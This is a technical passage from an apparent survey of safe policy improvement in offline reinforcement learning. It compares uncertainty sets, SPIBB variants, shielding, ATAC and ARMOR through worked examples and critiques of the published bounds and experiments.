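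In their example, an action leads to one of three outcomes worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior means of the probabilities are about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The data leave a lot of doubt about how the first two outcomes split, but the split is harmless because they are worth the same. An ordinary margin treats all errors alike, so it has to be wide enough to cover this harmless doubt, and the adversary can use the same width to make the bad outcome more likely. Behzadian and colleagues replace the L1 distance with a weighted sum

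Σ w(x′) |p(x′) − p̄(x′)|

where p̄ is the posterior mean, and give the bad outcome four times the weight of the others. At 80% confidence, the guaranteed return rises from −0.06 to 0.16. (A direct calculation from the same posterior gives 0.15 as the most that anyone can guarantee, so 0.16 is slightly too high, presumably because they worked with random samples. Either way, the weighted set loses almost nothing.)

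Their algorithm solves the nominal model to get approximate values, gives more weight to next states whose values are far from the middle, and then sets the smallest margin that still covers the required share of the posterior. They tested it on five standard problems at 95% confidence. The table shows how far the guaranteed return fell short of the nominal return, as a fraction of the nominal return, for L1 sets:

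| Problem | Bayesian, equal weights | Bayesian, optimised weights | No prior, equal weights | No prior, optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory management | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The weights reduced the shortfall by an average factor of 2.8 with a Bayesian model and 1.6 without a prior. Almost all of the improvement without a prior came from the two smallest problems. Weights can't help much when the margins are so wide that the adversary can do nearly anything. The theorem for the case without a prior also requires the analyst to choose the weights and set the margins using different data, which is a drawback when data are scarce.

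Unlike RSVF's sets, weighted sets contain the true model with the stated probability, so they are valid for the regret objective. The published weights may not suit that objective, because they depend on the value function for the ordinary return, whereas the difference between two policies' returns also depends on how often each policy visits a state. If both policies visit a state equally often and have the same values from there on, a wide margin in that state does no harm.

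*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that even Bayesian sets with the smallest possible span can be suboptimal for the percentile criterion. This fits Petrik and Russell's argument that a return guarantee doesn't require the set to contain the true model.

All the Bayesian methods here also divide δ among the state-action pairs. For the grid's 144 pairs and δ = 0.05, each margin must hold with probability 99.97%. Petrik and Russell drew 1,000 posterior samples per pair for their own, smaller problems. With 1,000 samples per pair on the grid, the analyst would expect fewer than one to fall outside the margin, and so would need many more to estimate it. Behzadian and colleagues call this way of dividing δ impractical when there are many states and actions.

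### One price behind many estimates

Even with better margins, rectangularity can make the method much too cautious when a single unknown affects many states and actions. In Petrik and colleagues' second experiment, for example, the owner of a battery buys electricity when it is cheap and sells when it is expensive. The state is the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the current price. The physics of the battery is well understood, so only the price movements are uncertain, and the owner's actions don't affect them.

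Suppose the owner can charge the battery quickly, as the baseline does, or slowly, which saves 0.1 in wear. Either way she will have one unit to sell tomorrow, at a price of 4 or 6. The estimated probability of each price is 0.5, and the errors in the two probabilities add up to at most 0.4, so the true probability of the higher price is between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected price is then between 4.6 and 5.4. Slow charging is better by exactly 0.1, because tomorrow's price doesn't depend on how she charged the battery.

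In an (x, a)-rectangular set, the adversary may choose one price distribution for slow charging and another for quick charging. The guaranteed improvement becomes

(4.6 + 0.1) − 5.4 = −0.7

and the regret objective keeps the baseline. This is the two-step gamble again, except that the policies now take different actions just before the price changes, so the uncertainty no longer cancels. The adversary's choice describes an impossible world in which the market responds to the speed of the owner's charger.

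An s-rectangular set, with one error budget for all the actions in a state as in Russel's definition, doesn't help. If the price estimate is off by 0.4, that error affects both actions, so the shared budget has to be at least 0.8 to include the true model. The adversary can then apply an error of 0.4 to each action, and the result is again −0.7. To prevent this, the set has to force both actions to use the same price distribution, at all levels of charge. Such a set isn't rectangular, so standard algorithms can't handle it.

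Algorithm 1 sets the error margin to zero for the baseline's action but leaves it at 0.4 for the other action, although both margins are for the same price. Quick charging is then worth 5 and slow charging 4.7 in the worst case, so the algorithm chooses quick charging and misses a certain gain. It is too cautious here because it keeps uncertainty that the policies share, whereas with state C it was too bold because it ignored uncertainty that affected them unequally.

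Knowing that there is only one price process improves the estimates, even if the set stays rectangular. The battery problem has about 1,000 state-action pairs but only ten price levels. With 5,500 samples, separate estimates would have five or six samples each, and the formula would give margins far above 2. Pooling the samples for each price level raises the average to 550 per estimate. The formula then gives a margin of 0.21 for ten distributions over ten price levels.

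### The 2016 experiments

In two experiments, Petrik and colleagues compared up to four methods: the nominal policy, the reward-adjusted MDP, the robust MDP and Algorithm 1. They did not compute the exact regret solution in either experiment, so the results are evidence only about the approximation.

The first problem is the website grid, which has 12 columns and three rows. Rewards depend only on the column and range from −3 to 5. Moves left or right fail 90% of the time in one row, but only 20% or 30% of the time in the others, and a failed move sends the customer to a random column. Moving up or down changes the row reliably but also leads to a random column. A good policy therefore sometimes gives up the customer's current column to leave the bad row. The baseline ignores rows, so it can't do this deliberately.

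With few samples, Algorithm 1 did significantly better than the other three methods. It kept the baseline where the model error was large and changed the policy where the error was small, as we would expect from the example with groups A and B.

The data came from a uniformly random policy, so the baseline's actions had no more records than other actions. This removes one of the two reasons for treating the baseline's transitions as exact, which makes it more impressive that Algorithm 1 still produced safe policies.

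The result's implications for the guarantee are less clear. At 3,000 samples, or about 21 records per pair, the formula still gives a margin of about 1.8. Below roughly 2,370 samples, every pair gets the maximum margin if the samples are spread evenly. Algorithm 1 would then return the baseline unchanged, because any other action could lead straight to the worst state and the rewards don't depend on the action. Yet Petrik and colleagues report significant improvements when data were scarce.

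The paper doesn't state δ, but no choice of δ could explain the difference. Even δ = 1, which gives no guarantee, produces a margin of 1.7 at 21 records. Uneven sampling would lower some of the margins, though probably not enough. The paper refers to an appendix for the construction of the error function, but that appendix contains only the proof of the simulation lemma. The experiment most likely used smaller margins than the formula requires. If so, it shows that the method can work well with informal margins, but the resulting policies were only observed to be safe over 40 runs, with no stated confidence level.

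The battery experiment is closer to a real application. Charge and price each have ten levels. Petrik and colleagues built the baseline by solving a version of the problem with the ten price levels merged into three, a simplification that a firm might really use. Low prices appeared in the samples more often than high ones, so the price estimates were much better in some states than in others.

The experiment used about 1,000 to 5,500 samples and averaged results over five runs. Algorithm 1 did best in most cases. The robust MDP without a baseline did about as well as the nominal policy, so robustness alone helped little here. The plot leaves out the reward-adjusted method.

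| Method | Website grid, 40 runs | Battery trading, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy | Could be much worse than the baseline with few samples | Similar to the robust MDP |
| Reward-adjusted MDP | Could be extremely conservative | Not shown |
| Robust MDP | Significantly worse than Algorithm 1 with few samples | Similar to the nominal policy |
| Algorithm 1 | Safe, and best with few samples | Best in most cases |

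The size of the battery result is unclear. The vertical axis is labeled as a percentage but runs from −0.20 to 0.15, whereas the same axis for the grid runs from −20 to 40. If the battery figures are percentages, no method differed from the baseline by more than about a fifth of one percent, and with only five runs the ranking could easily be due to chance. If they are fractions, the differences reached 15% or 20%, which would matter a great deal to a trading firm. The loss bounds are of no use here because, with a discount factor of 0.9999, the nominal policy's bound is informative only if every error is below about 0.0001.

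## What is gained by copying the baseline where data are scarce?

Algorithm 1 tends to keep the baseline where the estimates are poor. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), introduced by Laroche and colleagues, makes this an explicit rule. It counts how often each action appears in the log, and the new policy copies the baseline wherever the count is too low. ("Bootstrapping" here does not refer to resampling data.) The method needs no adversary, so computing its policy takes about as long as computing the nominal policy.

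The regret objective maximises the guaranteed improvement. SPIBB starts from a different problem, in which the worst case only sets a limit:

maximise ρ(π, P̂) subject to ρ(π, ξ) ≥ ρ(π_B, ξ) − ζ for every ξ ∈ Ξ

The best policy is now the one with the highest nominal return among those that lose at most ζ against the baseline in every model. If ζ is zero, all the policies within this limit, including the regret solution, are safe in the sense used so far. If ζ is positive, the guarantee is weaker, because the new policy may be worse than the baseline by up to ζ.

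This problem is no easier to solve exactly, because even checking the constraint for a single policy is NP-hard. SPIBB avoids the check by searching a smaller set of policies whose losses it can bound in advance. The policy it finds may therefore be worse than the best one that satisfies the constraint, as Laroche and colleagues acknowledge.

### The algorithm

1. Count the records N(x, a) of each state-action pair and build the nominal model.
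2. Mark every pair with fewer than N∧ records, where N∧ is a threshold that the analyst chooses.
3. Start with the baseline. Calculate the value of each action in the nominal model, assuming that the current policy makes all later decisions.
4. In each state, copy the baseline's probabilities for the marked actions. Give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest value.
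5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

The procedure converges to the policy with the highest nominal return among all those that copy the baseline at the marked pairs.

Suppose the company has a randomised rule for one kind of lapsed customer, with 40 decisions on record, and N∧ is 10:

| Action | Records | Nominal value | Baseline | Nominal policy | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
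| Leave alone | 24 | 15 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Email | 12 | 17 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Phone | 4 | 25 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The four phone calls went well, so the nominal policy phones everybody. SPIBB keeps the baseline's 0.1 probability of phoning and assigns the other 0.9 to email. This raises the nominal value from 16.6 to 17.8, well below the nominal policy's 25. But if the calls were lucky and phoning is worth only 10, the nominal policy earns 10, the baseline 15.1 and SPIBB 16.3. SPIBB beats the baseline by 1.2 in both cases because the two policies phone equally often, so the value of a call cancels out of the difference between them.

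SPIBB can only reassign probability that the baseline gives to well-recorded actions. A log from a deterministic baseline records only one action per state, so SPIBB would return the baseline unchanged. In the original voucher problem, which has ten trial records, raising the threshold N∧ from 10 to 11 changes the company's policy from mailing every lapsed customer to mailing none.

A variant of SPIBB lets the new policy lower the probability of a marked action but never raise it. If the four phone calls had gone badly and phoning had a nominal value of 12, SPIBB would still phone 10% of the customers, while the variant would stop phoning and email everyone. The safety theorem doesn't cover the variant, because four bad calls are also weak evidence. If phoning were really worth 25, dropping it would lose 0.1 × (25 − 17) = 0.8.

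### How many records the guarantee needs

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the SPIBB policy π loses at most ζ against the baseline in the true model, where

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N∧) × ln( 2|X| |A| 2^|X| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π, P̂) − ρ(π_B, P̂) ]

(The main text of the paper prints the logarithm outside the square root, but the appendix correctly puts it inside.) The last bracket is the improvement in the nominal model. If it is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

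This bound depends on N∧, which the analyst sets, so unlike the nominal policy's bound it holds however patchy the log is. The proof groups each well-recorded action with any rare actions that the baseline takes straight after it. If the baseline produced the log, every record of the first action is a sample of the whole sequence. Every choice that SPIBB can change then has at least N∧ samples, and a version of the simulation lemma bounds the error in each policy's return. Adding the errors for the new policy and the baseline gives the factor of 4. Laroche and colleagues suspect that 2 would be enough, which would cut the number of records required to a quarter.

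Even so, N∧ has to be very large for ζ to reach zero. In the voucher problem, where the nominal improvement is 2, the first term falls to 2 at 95% confidence only when N∧ is about 3.2 million. With N∧ = 10, the first term is about 1,140, although no policy in this problem can lose more than 100.

The main comparisons in the original paper used thresholds of 10 and 20. On the paper's 25-square grid, where no return exceeds 1, the first term of the theorem's bound is about 128 at N∧ = 20. It drops below 1 only when every state-action pair that SPIBB may change has about 330,000 records. The thresholds that work well in experiments are therefore tuning parameters, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the policies they produce.

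### SPIBB against the earlier methods

Laroche and colleagues ran much larger experiments than those from 2016. On the grid, an agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. The baseline's return is 0.4 and the best possible return is 0.6. For each dataset size, from 10 to 10,000 recorded histories, they generated 100,000 datasets and trained a policy on each one with every method.

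They report the mean return and the average return over the worst 1% of runs. The second is more relevant to safe policy improvement, because a company has only one log and cannot average its results over thousands of them.

| Method | Mean return | Average of the worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy | Above the baseline, but far from optimal | Poor, at times even with very large datasets |
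| High-confidence test | Cautious with little data, slightly above the nominal policy with more | Nearly safe |
| Robust MDP | Below the nominal policy | Too low to appear on the plot |
| Reward-adjusted MDP | Among the best | Below the baseline with small datasets |
| SPIBB | Slightly behind the best | Slightly unsafe only with a low threshold and 10 histories |
| SPIBB variant | Among the best | Above the baseline throughout |

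The nominal policy's bad runs came from actions that the baseline rarely takes, which may have only one or two records even in a big dataset. The robust MDP's policies were instead too cautious. They ignored the goal and stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log has the most records and the reward is reliably zero, apparently because heading for the goal had no better worst-case return than standing still.

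The earlier methods did not run as their theory prescribes. The robust and reward-adjusted methods include a final test against the baseline, but their policies always failed it, so the table shows policies that the test rejected. With the test, the robust method would have returned the baseline for any dataset below 50,000 histories. The high-confidence method did best at a nominal confidence of only 10%. The theory of the reward-adjusted MDP requires a penalty of about 100/√N on this grid, but the best results came from 0.003/√N, roughly 33,000 times smaller. At 0.004/√N the policy was too cautious to approach the goal, and at 0.002/√N it behaved like the nominal policy. None of the methods in the table, including SPIBB, had a useful guarantee at these settings, but the comparison does show that SPIBB is a better heuristic and less sensitive to its setting.

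How much SPIBB helps depends on the baseline. Laroche and colleagues tested it on randomly generated MDPs with four actions per state (and 50 states according to the main text, but 25 according to the appendix). They varied the baseline's return from 10% to 90% of the way between a random policy and the best one. With the weakest baseline, almost any change is an improvement, so the nominal and reward-adjusted policies were best in both the mean and the worst runs, and SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets. With the strongest baseline, only the SPIBB methods performed well in the worst runs. Even they could fall below the baseline by about half the distance between it and the optimum. The paper considers this loss acceptable and says the theorem predicts it. The loss is small because the baseline is already close to the optimum, but the theorem predicts very little, since it permits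 losses far larger than the largest possible return.

SPIBB's proof requires that the baseline produced the log. When a uniformly random policy produced the log for the grid instead, both SPIBB methods still clearly beat the others, but they were no longer completely safe with 20 histories or fewer and a threshold of 10 or less. The variant also did slightly worse than ordinary SPIBB. It normally drops actions with little data at little harm, because actions that a competent baseline rarely takes are usually poor. This advantage disappears with a random policy, which doesn't favor good actions over poor ones.

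### A budget in place of a threshold

A hard threshold treats nine records and no records alike, and then allows any change at all at the tenth. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget ε in each state. Every change in an action's probability uses up some of the budget, in proportion to that action's error:

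Σ over a of e(x, a) |π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)| ≤ ε

Ordinary SPIBB is the special case in which marked actions have an infinite error and all the others have an error of ε/2.

Suppose the errors in the three-action example are 0.2 for leaving alone, 0.3 for email and 0.5 for phoning, and the budget is 0.07. Moving probability from leaving alone to phoning uses 0.7 per unit and gains 10, while moving it to email uses 0.5 and gains 2. Phoning gives more gain for the budget, so Soft-SPIBB raises it from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers leaving alone from 0.6 to 0.5. The nominal gain is 1, but if phoning is really worth 10, the company loses 0.5. Soft-SPIBB makes a small risky change that SPIBB rules out, and the budget limits its size. It also can't make SPIBB's well-supported switch from leaving alone to email, which would use 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, more than the budget allows.

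The exact version solves a linear program in every state. The approximate version repeatedly moves probability from the action with the lowest value to the action with the largest gain per unit of error. Nadjahi and colleagues report that both versions did significantly better than earlier methods and claim that the approach is provably safe.

That claim depends on an assumption about how fast errors grow along a path. On average, the error at the next state-action pair may be at most κ times the error at the current one, with κ below 1/γ:

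Σ over x′, a′ of P*(x′|x, a) π_B(a′|x′) e(x′, a′) ≤ κ e(x, a)

In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) show that for every discount factor there is a simple problem that violates this assumption. If an action leads to n different states with equal probability and the log has N records of the action, each of those states has about N/n records, so its error is about √n times as large. With γ = 0.8, the assumption allows the error to grow by a factor of less than 1.25, but two next states already give a factor of 1.41. Any process that branches out spreads its records in this way. On the random MDPs from the earlier experiments, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption everywhere when the discount factor was above 0.6.

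This invalidates the proof, but it doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB produces unsafe policies. In the counterexample each state has only one action, so the baseline is the only policy and Soft-SPIBB can't do worse than it.

Another theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues avoids the assumption, but it covers only policies that look at least as good as the baseline in every state when judged by the baseline's action values. Their algorithms don't ensure this if they improve the policy more than once. Scholl and colleagues also see no way to justify the proof's use of Hoeffding's inequality on values calculated from the nominal model, because the inequality applies to averages of independent observations.

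Their repair adds the missing condition to the algorithm and measures the baseline's action values differently, by averaging the returns that the log shows after each action. The performance-difference identity then gives a short proof. At each visit to a state, the new policy's advantage has one part that the estimated values predict and another that comes from errors in those estimates. The added condition makes the predicted part at least zero. The budget limits the harm from errors to εG_max, where G_max is the largest possible total reward in a single run. There are 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits, so the total loss is at most

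εG_max/(1 − γ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof needs independent returns for each pair, so the analyst can't simply count overlapping stretches of the same customer's history.

The error function for this theorem is √( (2/N) × ln( 2|X| |A| / δ ) ), without the factor 2^|X|, because the analyst estimates one number per pair instead of a whole distribution. The theorem still needs a lot of data. On the 25-square grid, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires a budget of 0.005, and moving a tenth of the probability from one action to another would then take about 26,500 independent returns for each action. Scholl and colleagues likewise conclude from their tests that the guarantees need huge amounts of data to be useful. They also tried an error function that shrinks faster when returns vary little, but it didn't significantly improve the algorithms' performance.

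Every method was run 10,000 times on random MDPs and on Wet Chicken, in which a boat receives more reward the closer it drifts to a waterfall but must start again if it goes over. The best of the SPIBB family was a heuristic version of Soft-SPIBB that counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. Like the variant of ordinary SPIBB, it has no safety proof. In these performance tests, the best thresholds for ordinary SPIBB were 10 and 7, and the soft methods ran with δ = 1, which is a confidence level of zero.

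### Getting more out of each record

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, remove the factor 2^|X| from SPIBB's theorem by converting the problem into one in which every action has at most two possible next states. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, restate the resulting bound:

N∧ ≤ 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 8|X|² |A|² / δ )

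The published formula has ζ where the algebra gives ζ². The logarithm for the 25-square grid drops from 25.6 to 14.3, so the guarantee needs 44% fewer records. With 118,000 states and four actions, the logarithm drops from about 82,000 to 31. For the two-state voucher problem, the old bound is slightly better.

Wienhöft and colleagues also give a sharper formula for ζ based on the beta distribution. On the grid with N∧ = 20, it cuts the first term of ζ from 128 to about 63, and the number of records needed to bring this term below 1 falls from 330,000 to about 130,000. Even so, thresholds of 10 or 20 are still thousands of times too low.

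Engelen and colleagues use knowledge about the environment to combine data. Often several state-action pairs share the same unknown probability. If the company knows that a voucher works equally well in the North and the South, it can combine the two sets of records. Their parametric SPIBB adds the counts of two pairs whenever all their outcomes have the same probabilities, then applies the threshold to the total. The analyst has to know which pairs match, but not what the probabilities are.

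The analyst can also remove actions that cannot be part of any optimal policy. This requires calculating, for each state, the return that the best policy would get if every random outcome were the worst possible, and the return if every outcome were the best possible. If one action guarantees at least 5 and another can never earn more than 4, the analyst can delete the second without looking at any data. Ordinary SPIBB would keep copying that action from the baseline for as long as its count stayed below N∧. A more precise test uses software that checks systems of polynomial constraints, but one solver took six hours to determine that a single state-action pair had to stay, and another stopped without an answer after twelve.

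The experiments covered five problems, with 1,024 runs each and N∧ = 200 for the main comparison. Combining records cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on the grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Deleting useless actions cut it by a factor of up to 100 in Taxi and Pac-Man but had no effect on the other three problems.

However, combining records made some bad runs worse. In Taxi, rock-paper-scissors and a resource-gathering problem, the average of the worst runs fell below the baseline and was lower than with ordinary SPIBB. When many pairs share one estimate, an unlucky sample distorts the policy in all of them at once. Engelen and colleagues point out that a threshold of N∧ = 1,000 reduces the problem and that all the losses stayed within the permitted ζ. The second point is weak because ζ for rock-paper-scissors was about 41 at N∧ =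 200, and no policy can lose more than 40 if a round is worth at most one point either way. At N∧ = 1,000, ζ was about 19.

### When the baseline itself is dangerous

Copying the baseline where data are scarce makes sense only if the baseline is acceptable there. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield that forbids actions with too high a risk of reaching unsafe states, such as a hole in the ice. The user must specify which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible.

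The shield is a small robust MDP with an interval for each transition probability, derived from the log. For every action, the algorithm calculates the worst-case chance of reaching a target before an unsafe state, assuming the best possible actions follow. It forbids any action for which this chance is at most 1 − θ. It then spreads the baseline's probability for forbidden actions evenly over the permitted ones and runs SPIBB with this shielded baseline.

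The guarantee of approximate improvement now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline, which may earn less than the original baseline if the forbidden actions were profitable. A manager therefore has no guarantee of earning at least today's profit.

The protection also applies to single actions rather than whole policies. Suppose a robot can walk straight to the exit or wait, and waiting has a 10% chance of an accident at each step. With θ = 0.2, the shield permits waiting because the robot can still leave safely at the next step with probability 0.9. A policy that always waits therefore passes the shield, even though it is certain to have an accident eventually. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that the shield does not account for past risk, a choice they made to keep the calculation tractable.

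In tests on four problems, with 1,000 runs for each dataset size, the shielded versions of the methods generally did better than the unshielded ones when data were scarce, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. With a lot of data, the two did about equally well. The difference was largest in a Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states, where the worst runs with the shield were better than the average run without it at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, an 8 × 8 grid with holes, the shielded policies almost never had a negative return. With little data, they avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal.

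Much of this benefit probably comes from the extra information given to the shield. The thresholds were only 3 or 7 records. On Frozen Lake, the interval around a probability estimated from three records is wider than the range from 0 to 1, so the records rule out almost nothing. The shield also has information about where the holes are and which moves can lead into them, which the unshielded methods did not have. With intervals this wide, there may be no action that satisfies the limit θ. The algorithm then permits the least risky action and others close to it in risk, and the safety theorem no longer applies.

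### Threshold or regret objective?

No experiment compares SPIBB directly with the regret objective. Nobody seems to have computed the exact regret solution on these benchmarks, and Laroche and colleagues left Algorithm 1 out of their comparison. Their baselines give every action some probability, and they argue that Algorithm 1 then treats all transitions as exact and returns the nominal policy. They add that the algorithm is slow to run many times and that the test needed to make it safe always failed in their experiments.

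In the voucher problem, suppose the estimated return rate stays at 0.4 as the trial grows, and the company knows the baseline's transitions. Under the regret objective, the company adopts vouchers once the error margin falls below 0.3, which takes about 129 records at 95% confidence, according to the radius formula.

| Rule | Voucher records before adoption | Guarantee at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
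| SPIBB with N∧ = 10 | 10 | None of any use |
| Regret objective | About 129 | No loss |
| SPIBB with N∧ from its theorem | About 3.2 million | No loss |

With a threshold of the size used in practice, SPIBB gives up less improvement than the regret objective but has no meaningful guarantee. If both have to guarantee no loss, SPIBB gives up far more, because its theorem, like the reward adjustment, has to allow for mistakes that move customers between states worth +50 and −50, while the regret objective uses the states' actual values. The gap would be smaller in a problem where mistakes really do that much harm.

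Rectangular margins can reverse the order. In the battery example, the regret objective rules out slow charging, despite its certain gain, until the margin falls below 0.05. Parametric SPIBB would combine the price records for both speeds, so the unknown price would cancel when it compared the two. It would switch to slow charging as soon as the combined count reached the threshold.

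## Does the idea carry over to neural networks?

The methods described so far need a finite list of states, but a walking robot's state consists of joint angles and speeds, which can take infinitely many values. Reinforcement learning handles such problems with neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights. A network takes a description of the state and returns an action, a value or a prediction of the next state.

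Most of the earlier methods fail here. No two recorded states are identical, so almost every state-action pair has a count of one or zero. The radius formula then gives a margin above 2 everywhere, and SPIBB with a threshold of 10 returns the baseline unchanged. The robust Bellman update also fails, because it stores a value for every state and ranks all possible next states.

One repair is to replace exact counts with pseudo-counts, in which a record of an action counts towards the current state to the extent that the recorded state resembles it. Laroche and colleagues did this in SPIBB-DQN, a neural version of SPIBB. Where an action's pseudo-count is too low, the network's training target is calculated as if the policy will copy the baseline's probability for that action. This worked well on a navigation task, where distance is a natural measure of resemblance. Resemblance between camera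 images is much harder to define, and SPIBB's proof doesn't cover pseudo-counts. In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out that tabular methods of this kind lose their guarantee when researchers use heuristics to extend them to neural networks.

### Keeping every model that fits the log

Another approach measures how well a whole model fits the logged data, rather than its error in each state. The analyst chooses a class of models, such as all the settings of one network's weights, and the uncertainty set contains every model in the class that fits almost as well as the best one.

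The voucher trial shows how this works. Suppose the return rate q is the only unknown. The misfit of q to ten records with four returns is the negative log-likelihood:

−4 ln q − 6 ln(1 − q)

This is smallest at q = 0.4. It is only 0.54 higher at 0.25, where vouchers stop paying for themselves. Standard large-sample theory suggests a tolerance of about 1.9 for one unknown at 95% confidence, so the set still includes models in which vouchers lose money. If the observed rate stays at 0.4 as the trial grows, the gap widens by 0.054 with each record, and 0.25 drops out of the set after about 36 records. Excluding 0.25 with the L1 margin took about 129 records, though that margin doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation.

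In states with no data, models can make different predictions and still fit the data equally well, so the adversary can choose among them. The model class may still limit this choice, because changing a network's prediction for one state also changes its predictions for similar states. In the battery example, the analyst could choose a class in which the price never depends on the charging speed. The unknown price would then cancel in the comparison with the baseline, as it should.

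### A value function as the adversary

Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC), the method of Cheng and colleagues, doesn't model transitions. It trains an actor network, which is the new policy, against a critic network, which estimates values. The baseline has to be the policy that produced the log.

The method starts from another form of the performance-difference identity. The earlier form averaged over the states that the new policy visits. This one averages over the baseline's states, which are the ones in the log:

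ρ(π, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*) = 1/(1 − γ) × E_log[ q(x, π) − q(x, a) ]

Here q(x, a) is the true value of taking action a and following the new policy afterwards, and q(x, π) is its average over the new policy's actions. In the nominal voucher model, mailing a lapsed customer is worth 22 and waiting one month before mailing is worth 20. Lapsed customers make up 0.2 of the baseline's occupancy, so the improvement is 0.2 × (22 − 20) / 0.2 = 2, as before.

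Since nobody knows q, the critic supplies a pessimistic substitute, f. It picks f to minimise

E_log[ f(x, π) − f(x, a) ] + β E_log[ (f(x, a) − r(x, a) − γ Σ P*(x′|x, a) f(x′, π))² ]

The first term is the new policy's apparent gain over the baseline. The second is a penalty for values that contradict the recorded rewards and transitions. In practice, the critic estimates this penalty from samples. A small β gives the critic more freedom to contradict the data, which makes the method more pessimistic. The actor then looks for the policy with the largest apparent gain under the critic's f.

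With unlimited data, the result is safe for every β ≥ 0. The apparent gain is no larger than the critic's minimum, which is at most (1 − γ) times the true improvement because the true q has no penalty. The baseline's own apparent gain is zero for any f, because f(x, π_B) is the average of f(x, a) over the recorded actions. The best policy's apparent gain is therefore at least zero, and so is its true improvement. The proof assumes that the critic's class contains the true q of every candidate policy and that the actor's class contains the baseline.

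At β = 0 the critic ignores the rewards, and the actor can do no better than imitate the baseline. A company could therefore start at zero and raise β slowly while watching the results. Cheng and colleagues call this property robust policy improvement, because safety doesn't depend on finding exactly the right β.

With N records, the property holds only approximately. Their bound on the loss against the baseline is of the order of

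V_max/(1 − γ) × [ √(d/N) + β V_max d/N ]

plus any error in optimising the actor, where d measures the complexity of the two classes. The second term explains why a very large β is dangerous. If β grows in proportion to N^(2/3), the method can also compete with any policy whose states and actions the log covers well, with a loss that shrinks as N^(−1/3).

Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a set of logs from simulated robots, with ten runs per log. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. The last column gives scores for a version of ATAC that maximises the worst-case return without subtracting the baseline's return.

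| Log | Policy that produced it | ATAC | Without the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Walker, medium replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| Pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
| Relocate, human | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The second and third rows show the benefit of the baseline most clearly. Without it, the policy performed well below the one that produced the log, even though each version used its own best β. Each β was chosen by trying the policies in the simulator. A company with only a log can't do that, although starting from β = 0 makes trying policies less risky.

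ATAC failed on all eight logs of human demonstrations or mixtures of demonstrations and imitations of them. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the human operators' actions depended on more than the current state, so no policy in the actor's class could reproduce them. If so, the baseline was not among the candidate policies, and the proof did not apply.

The evaluation also covered every saved policy from every run and every β, including those saved before training finished. On most of the other logs, more than half of these policies beat the baseline. But on the replay logs for the hopper and the walker, about 30% scored at least 90% below the baseline. A wide range of settings works, but an unlucky choice can still perform far worse than the baseline.

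### A transition model as the adversary

A company may want to protect a policy that didn't produce its log, for instance because it bought the log from another firm. ATAC can't do this. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem by making the adversary a model of the environment. Their method, ARMOR, has almost the same objective as the 2016 paper:

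2016: max over π of min over ξ ∈ Ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ]

ARMOR: max over π of min over M ∈ M_α of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_B, M) ]

Only the set differs: M_α contains every model whose misfit to the log is within α of the lowest misfit. The misfit is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded transitions plus a squared error for the rewards, so ARMOR also allows for unknown rewards, which Petrik and colleagues do not.

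If the true model is in M_α and the baseline is a candidate policy, the two-line proof from 2016 applies unchanged. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that, as far as they know, earlier guarantees of this type covered only the policy that collected the data. They don't cite the 2016 paper, whose guarantee covers any baseline in problems where the states can be listed.

In the ARMOR paper's illustration, a robot starts in the middle of five cells. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost gives 1. The log contains only moves to the left, while the baseline always moves right. An ordinary offline method learns to go left, the only direction it has data for. ARMOR goes right, because in some models that fit the log the baseline gets a reward of 1 there, and the only way to be sure of matching the baseline is to copy it. For the same reason, ARMOR would go right even if the rightmost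 cell actually gave no reward. It would then miss a certain reward of 0.1, but the result would still be safe because the baseline misses it too.

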